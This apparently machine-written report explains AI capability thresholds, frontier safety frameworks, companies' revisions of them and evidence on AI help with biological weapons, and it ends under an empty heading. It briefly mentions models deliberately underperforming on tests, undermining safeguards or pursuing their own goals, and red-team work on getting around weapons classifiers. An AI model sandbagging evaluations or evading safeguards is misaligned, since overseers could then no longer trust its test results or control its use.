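# AI capability thresholds that may be crossed before institutions are ready

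## What a capability threshold is and when one arrives early

A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, that should trigger stronger safeguards or another planned response when an AI model reaches it. For example, several AI companies have published policies that call for extra protections before they release a model able to guide someone with little scientific training through making a biological weapon. Researchers, companies and governments have named other thresholds, including the ability to carry out large cyberattacks and to speed up AI research. The concern is that a model may reach a threshold before the companies, regulators and agencies that should respond are ready.

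These thresholds apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes quickly. In mid-2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and far stronger models have since replaced all of them. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do. Refusals, account checks and restricted release limit what users can get from a model, while security measures protect its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, which developers use to judge whether it has reached a threshold. A company's safety framework is the published policy that lists its thresholds, its tests and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

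### What a threshold measures

Some thresholds in AI policy are based on something other than capability. Koessler and colleagues distinguish between thresholds for training compute, capability and estimated risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds thresholds for outcomes. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

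| Set on | Example | Stands in for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training | Capability, and through it risk | Some small models are dangerous and some large ones harmless |
| Capability | Can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Risk | Leaves out who has access and how well society can defend itself |
| Estimated risk | Raises the yearly chance of a given attack by more than a set amount | Actual harm | The estimates are unreliable |
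| Outcome | Would make possible a named catastrophe that existing tools do not | Actual harm, by way of a described scenario | Testers must judge a whole chain of events |

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Other industries set limits on it directly. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers lack the long records of failures that aviation regulators can use.

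Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the calculation for deliberate misuse as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success. The risk that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts a year that succeed 2% of the time and cost $1 million each give $20 million of expected harm. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $45 million, and the model has added $25 million. A limit of $20 million in added harm would catch this model and a limit of $30 million would not.

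That sum depends on the number of willing attackers and the terms of release as well as the model's ability. A model that only vetted customers can use adds less harm than the same model with weights that anyone can download, so Anterola and colleagues multiply by a factor for release conditions. Their inputs for cyberattacks are illustrative guesses, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support any number.

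Most safety frameworks use capability thresholds because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to harm than compute is. Koessler and colleagues recommend basing these thresholds on risk. Their method is to decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the threshold at the level of ability where risk would exceed the limit. Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

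Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on what the threshold measures. Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattack as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, and point out that a model could meet OpenAI's without meeting Google DeepMind's.

### The if-then form

A threshold has an effect only when someone attaches a response to it, usually through an if-then commitment. The developer commits that if a test shows a model has ability X, it will delay further development or release until protections Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) applies this to the weapons example, where Y has two parts. Even determined users must reliably fail to get the weapons advice, and the model's weights must be stored where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A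 developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model.

This arrangement is attractive because people can sign up to it without agreeing on when or whether X will arrive. Those who expect X within a year get protections soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little beyond the tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations under this arrangement as tripwires rather than forecasts.

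If-then commitments still require some forecasting, because the response takes time to build and someone has to guess when to start. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) reserves the if-then form for threats whose remedies are burdensome or need long preparation, since a developer can adopt an easy remedy at once. By that rule, the thresholds on the list are the ones whose responses take longest.

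The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how developers tend to make the decision in two steps. They first check whether the model has crossed an enabling capability threshold, meaning that it could enable extreme harm without added safeguards. If it has, they add safeguards and apply an acceptable training or deployment threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to train the model further or release it. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released without violating its developer's policy.

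Whether the remaining risk seems acceptable then depends largely on what the developer compares it with. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, keeps the limit steady, but it can handicap a careful company whose rivals take fewer precautions. A developer that counts only what its model adds to tools already on the market may find that each release adds little risk while the total keeps rising. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

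### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

Every if-then commitment depends on knowing whether its "if" condition has been met, and testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested with the wrong prompts, tools or extra training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound.

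In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone relying on the 5% figure would have ruled out an ability the model already had.

Passing a test can also mislead. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model may have memorised similar tasks from its training data. Uplift studies measure how much better or faster people do a task with an AI model than without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the organisers of these studies supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. A pass is good evidence of ability on the test, but people still have to judge what it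 implies about real harm.

For some years, developers could use easy tests to argue that a model posed little risk. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about pathogens is very unlikely to guide a novice through making one. That argument fails once models pass the tests. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models had reached this point in biology, and that quick tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. A long laboratory trial also left the question open, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

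Harder tests reduce uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they take more time and resources. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes, he argues, its developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons between models take a few days, and that tests of specific obstacles take between a few days and a couple of weeks. Full simulations with human participants need so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

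### Warning levels

A model's failure on a capability test gives weak reassurance, so developers set a warning level below the real threshold and act when a model reaches it. The buffer between the two has to cover both the time between tests and the time needed to build safeguards.

Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs nine months to install safeguards. If a model passes the warning level the day after a test, the developer will learn of it six months later and finish the safeguards nine months after that. The warning level therefore has to be at least fifteen months of progress below the threshold. If progress then doubles in speed, models will cross that gap in seven and a half months, and the safeguards could be seven and a half months late.

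More frequent tests help with that problem, but they would not help if the milder ability did not come first, a possibility Barnett and Thiergart raise. A new training method, or a better way of using an existing model, could produce the milder ability and the dangerous one together, leaving no warning period.

### Four dates for each threshold

The same arithmetic applies to governments and whole industries, usually over longer periods. Four dates make one threshold comparable with another:

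- **First clear warning:** someone publishes a specific account of the ability and why it would matter.
- **Agreed definition:** the parties who must respond settle what would count as reaching it.
- **Crossing:** a frontier model first has the ability.
- **Response in force:** the safeguards, rules or staff are at work, as opposed to announced.

Warning time is the interval between the first clear warning and the crossing. Anyone can calculate it afterwards from the two dates. Preparation time is how long an institution needs to decide on a response, fund it and put it into force. A company and a parliament facing the same threshold will have very different preparation times.

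Each of the dates involves judgement. For instance, one group may agree on a definition while another does not. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging industry consensus on a core biological threshold, and nine months later its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) did the same for cyber thresholds. Yet *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues found that company definitions differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify a crossing. When a model is in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, the crossing is best recorded as a range of months.

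A government needs more than a law to have a response in force. Mengesha and colleagues argue that officials should settle long in advance who will respond to a crossing, what powers those people will have, and which experts and funds they can draw on. In a pilot study, they rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises and judged that in the vast majority of cases the capability would not be available in time without earlier preparation. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the result is an illustration of the problem rather than a measurement of it.

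### A correct forecast and a late response

An invented example of a threshold is an AI model being able to pass a bank's remote identity check as a person who does not exist. In January 2030, researchers publish a warning and forecast that a model will cross this threshold in June 2033. Banks, AI developers and the regulator argue about what should count as crossing it. In January 2032, they agree on success in nine out of ten attempts against the checks that large banks use. The regulator starts work only then. It needs nine months to consult and twelve to pass new rules, and the banks need another nine to replace their systems.

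| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First clear warning | January 2030 |
| Agreed definition | January 2032 |
| Crossing | June 2033, as forecast |
| Response in force | July 2034 |

The warning time was 41 months and the preparation time was 30, which gave the regulator 11 months to spare on the day of the warning. The new checks came into force 13 months after the crossing because the regulator waited 24 months for a definition before starting to prepare. The forecast was right to the month, so a better one would not have helped.

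"Early" can therefore mean earlier than forecast or earlier than the response, and a crossing can be one without the other. In the invented example, the threshold was crossed when forecast but 13 months before the regulator was ready. Had the regulator begun in January 2030, the new checks would have been in force by July 2032. A model that crossed the threshold in December 2032 would then have arrived six months earlier than forecast but five months after the checks took effect. Forecasting errors do harm when they are larger than the gap between the response taking effect and the forecast date. A crossing in January 2032 would have come six months before even these earlier checks were in force.

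## How AI companies write and revise their thresholds

No law required the first safety frameworks. Anthropic published the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British research institute for AI policy. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and it specified much of the detail in advance. Testers had to retest models every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and leave a safety buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

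Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included these three developers, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies could write their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty and no body to judge whether a company had crossed one.

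*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts twelve published frameworks by the end of 2025 and describes how legislators have begun to build on them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, and a company that can be fined for breaking its own policy has a reason to make vaguer promises. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

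### Three frameworks side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; AI research; harmful manipulation; misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold per domain | High and Critical | Critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm |
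| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| What follows | The company's own planned safeguards, with stronger ones recommended to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Tighter security, and a reasoned case for safety before release |

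Companies set thresholds for different domains, even when they build similar products. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has no threshold for models that deliberately underperform on tests or undermine their safeguards, and treats both as research topics.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025, OpenAI used these criteria to remove persuasion, one of its original categories. A related category, harmful manipulation, has since been included in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. That framework covers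 single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

OpenAI starts with automated tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies. It then judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team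 remains.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The trust can ask for an outside review at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission one only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. At both companies, the executives who run the business usually make the final decision on whether a product is too dangerous to release.

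### Grades from outside

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have improved a great deal by adopting what other companies already did.

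Stelling and colleagues criticize the companies' thresholds for not following from any stated limit on risk. They wanted each company to say how likely and how severe a harm it would accept, and every company scored below 25% on this. The companies tended to refer to "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without giving conditions that an outsider could check. If a company never states its limit, outsiders can't tell when it raises that limit.

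The companies have a partial defence, since Anterola and colleagues could not quantify the biological risk either. SaferAI's scores also measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that cannot estimate the probability of an attack can still set a measurable condition, such as the test result that would make it stop.

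The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than companies' written policies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in each domain, and the institute averaged the results on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

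| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments but still had no published framework more than two years later. Small differences in the table mean little, because each expert chose how to weight the evidence. The broad findings deserve more confidence because they match SaferAI's, even though SaferAI used a different method and graded a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Both assessments found a shortage of measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal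 body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

### Marginal risk

Such conditions rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with models already available, which can lead to "risk creep". Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack is 1%, and developers release a model only if it adds no more than half a percentage point. Ten releases that add 0.4 points each will all pass, and the yearly chance will rise to 5%. If the developers had instead capped the total increase at one point above the original 1%, the third release would have failed.

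A moving baseline can also hide existing risk. If two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, withdrawing either model would leave attackers with the other. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the two models together account for all the added risk.

The leading frameworks use both fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biological weapons by comparison with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by comparison with the best AI models of 2023. Those baselines are fixed, but OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A company can therefore accurately record that its model has crossed a threshold and still require weaker safeguards because a rival's model crossed it first.

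There is a reasonable case for comparing models this way, since withholding a model that adds no risk deprives users of its benefits without making anyone safer. Anthropic tries to prevent misuse of the comparison by adding requirements. If it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must say how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These requirements make the reasoning easier to see, but they don't limit the total risk, and no company is responsible for adding up the risk from everyone's models.

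### What Anthropic no longer promises to do alone

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy ended the company's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second column unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

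The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest at the AI research threshold. It recommends that developers protect their models even against theft by top-tier states, but its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on how to achieve such security. The gap is small for known biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections.

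Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross the AI research threshold. In the first, it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, and it would wait until its own precautions were as good. Neither promise applies to a close race with a careless rival, the case that critics of racing worry about most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but has not promised to.

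In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself against them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. The goals can push work forward, but Anthropic can revise them, and it promises only to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet that goal.

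The July 2026 update, version 3.4, kept the two columns. Its main change narrowed the AI research threshold so that a model does not cross it if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic also guaranteed the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and required itself to disclose when it redacts the public version.

Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, defended Anthropic's new approach in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of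 trust. He thinks Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

GovAI takes a position somewhere between the two. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Under the old wording, Anthropic may well have promised more than it would have done under pressure. But outsiders had a definite promise to hold the company to, and a goal that the company sets and grades itself is a weaker substitute.

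### When a rival releases a riskier model

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its safeguard requirements in a domain if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that domain without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

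Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day. The protection offered by the last condition depends on the rival's conduct, since almost any safeguard would satisfy it if the rival had none. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI would judge it after the rival's release had already raised the baseline. The requirement to make the adjustment public is probably the most useful condition, because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI relies on the clause.

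Google DeepMind kept more discretion than OpenAI and gave no comparable list of conditions. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that some measures benefit society much less unless other developers also apply them. It presented these measures as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

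### Whether thresholds loosen as they come near

Reviewers for the institute described the retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost", reflecting a suspicion that companies find reasons to relax a rule just as it is about to constrain them. The timing of several revisions fits this suspicion.

| Revision | Company's reason | What was close at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | The main danger is many users getting round the safeguards, rather than theft by a few employees | Anthropic put the standard into effect eight days later |
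| February 2026: Anthropic ends its promise to limit its own risk whatever rivals do | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that an AI research threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| July 2026: Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold | The threshold should catch only progress that is likely to keep accelerating | Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later |
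| August 2026: OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework | The old text no longer fits the systems it is building | A model in development seemed to have reached the Critical level for cyberattack |

The timing of a revision alone can't show whether a company is weakening a threshold or correcting it, because a company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, and honest corrections would cluster then too. Some early changes had practical causes. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders need change logs that give reasons to tell adaptation from weakening, and Anthropic publishes one.

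A better test of a revision is whether it removed a duty that was about to apply. The May 2025 change did, since Anthropic would otherwise have needed defences against those insiders within days. The February 2026 revision is similar. Under the earlier policy, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research would have crossed a threshold that required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The current table has no such threshold. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a similar argument, under the heading of misaligned systems, and says it expects to meet that standard but cannot guarantee it.

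The July 2026 change fits the charge less well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. But according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold even under the narrower definition. It based this on the models it expected to build, and thought, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not yet met it.

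OpenAI's rewrite came as the company faced the strictest rule in its framework, which requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. That rule, or the concern behind it, led OpenAI to pause work on its Astra model and to pause other training for about two weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards for release. In April 2025, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It announced the rewrite sixteen months later, when it already had evidence that one might have reached it.

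## Help with biological weapons

Companies define their thresholds for biological weapons by who gets the help and what they could make with it. The lower threshold covers help for people with some scientific training who want to make a known weapon, and the higher one covers help for experts, including those working for states, who want to develop a new one. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, while OpenAI calls them High and Critical. Both companies also apply them to chemical weapons.

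*CB Threat Models* reproduces Anthropic's description of a CB-1 model as one that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, or help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-2 model as one that could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and without human involvement.

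Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". If a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, one tester could call that a doubling and another a gain of five percentage points, and neither could tell from the definitions whether it was enough.

### Stronger safeguards before a clear answer

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had applied to any previous model.

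Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections. Its policy called for them whenever it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them early, when it believed that its previous model did not need them but that models due soon might.

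The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To protect the model's weights from theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. A leading model's weights are so large that copying them out under these limits would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

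OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and complete tasks for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High as a precaution.

Both companies therefore had a response in place before anyone had confirmed that a model had crossed the threshold, which is how a warning level should work. But Anthropic's safeguards had a large gap for 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The danger was reduced because a company can identify its contractors more easily than its customers.

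Anthropic has since become more definite about the threshold itself.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's view of the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Stronger safeguards not needed |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Not yet determined |
| Early 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Likely crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Crossed |

The crossing is best dated to a period that began in May 2025 and ended by September 2026. Company safeguards were in place for most of that period and still are. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a public version with strong biological safeguards and a less restricted one that vetted research organisations could apply to use. OpenAI kept its biological safeguards on later models, and in 2026 it ran a bug bounty to test the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

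These safeguards hinder legitimate researchers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. If Anthropic judged that change correctly, most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work.

### What virologists scored and what they expected

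The companies could no longer rule the threshold out, in large part because of test scores. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes its 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, which the two groups developed with 57 expert virologists. Many are about why an experiment went wrong, the kind of thing virologists usually learn from colleagues.

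The virologists answered questions in their own specialties with internet access, and averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, and METR reports that it beat 94% of the experts. The human scores look low partly because an answer gets credit only if it identifies all the true statements in a list and no false ones.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another model that scored highly, says the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The model's developers used only the questions without images, which were 107 of the 279 in their version. Experts averaged 21% on those questions, so models' advantage over humans does not depend on the ability to read images.

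Experts had expected this result much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that more than half of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most of the specialists predicted that a model would match a top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. SecureBio's testing showed that o3 had done so by April 2025.

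The specialists surveyed also estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including the one that o3 turned out to have.

The experts gave the fivefold higher figure for a hypothetical future in which a model could pass the test, so it does not show that they thought the risk had already risen. Many may also have assumed that such a model would be more useful in other ways. A later panel gave its estimates after o3's result, and its median was again 0.3%. That panel had different members and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, o3's result seems to have changed expert opinion less than the first survey implied.

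### Novices at the bench

The later panel was forecasting the outcome of a laboratory trial. Making a biological weapon takes physical work that written tests don't measure, and most earlier studies of AI help with such work were very small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study so far. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

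The participants worked four hours a day in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. Staff gave them safety training and told them what to achieve, but not how. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
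|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups differed by only one person on the core tasks, which means little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step in 21 cases. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a participant 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, and the low end would mean that AI moderately hindered participants.

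The trial was good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against AI doubling the odds of finishing the core tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling.

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. These forecasters had also expected more uplift in wet lab skill than the results showed.

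| Median forecast of success on the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Proven forecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Experts thus underestimated how soon models would answer difficult questions, then overestimated how much those models would help a beginner in the laboratory. The virologists made the largest error, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

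After seeing the results, 65 of the respondents returned to the survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the others, their median estimate would be 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold gain in skill would roughly double the risk, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection.

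### How both results can be true

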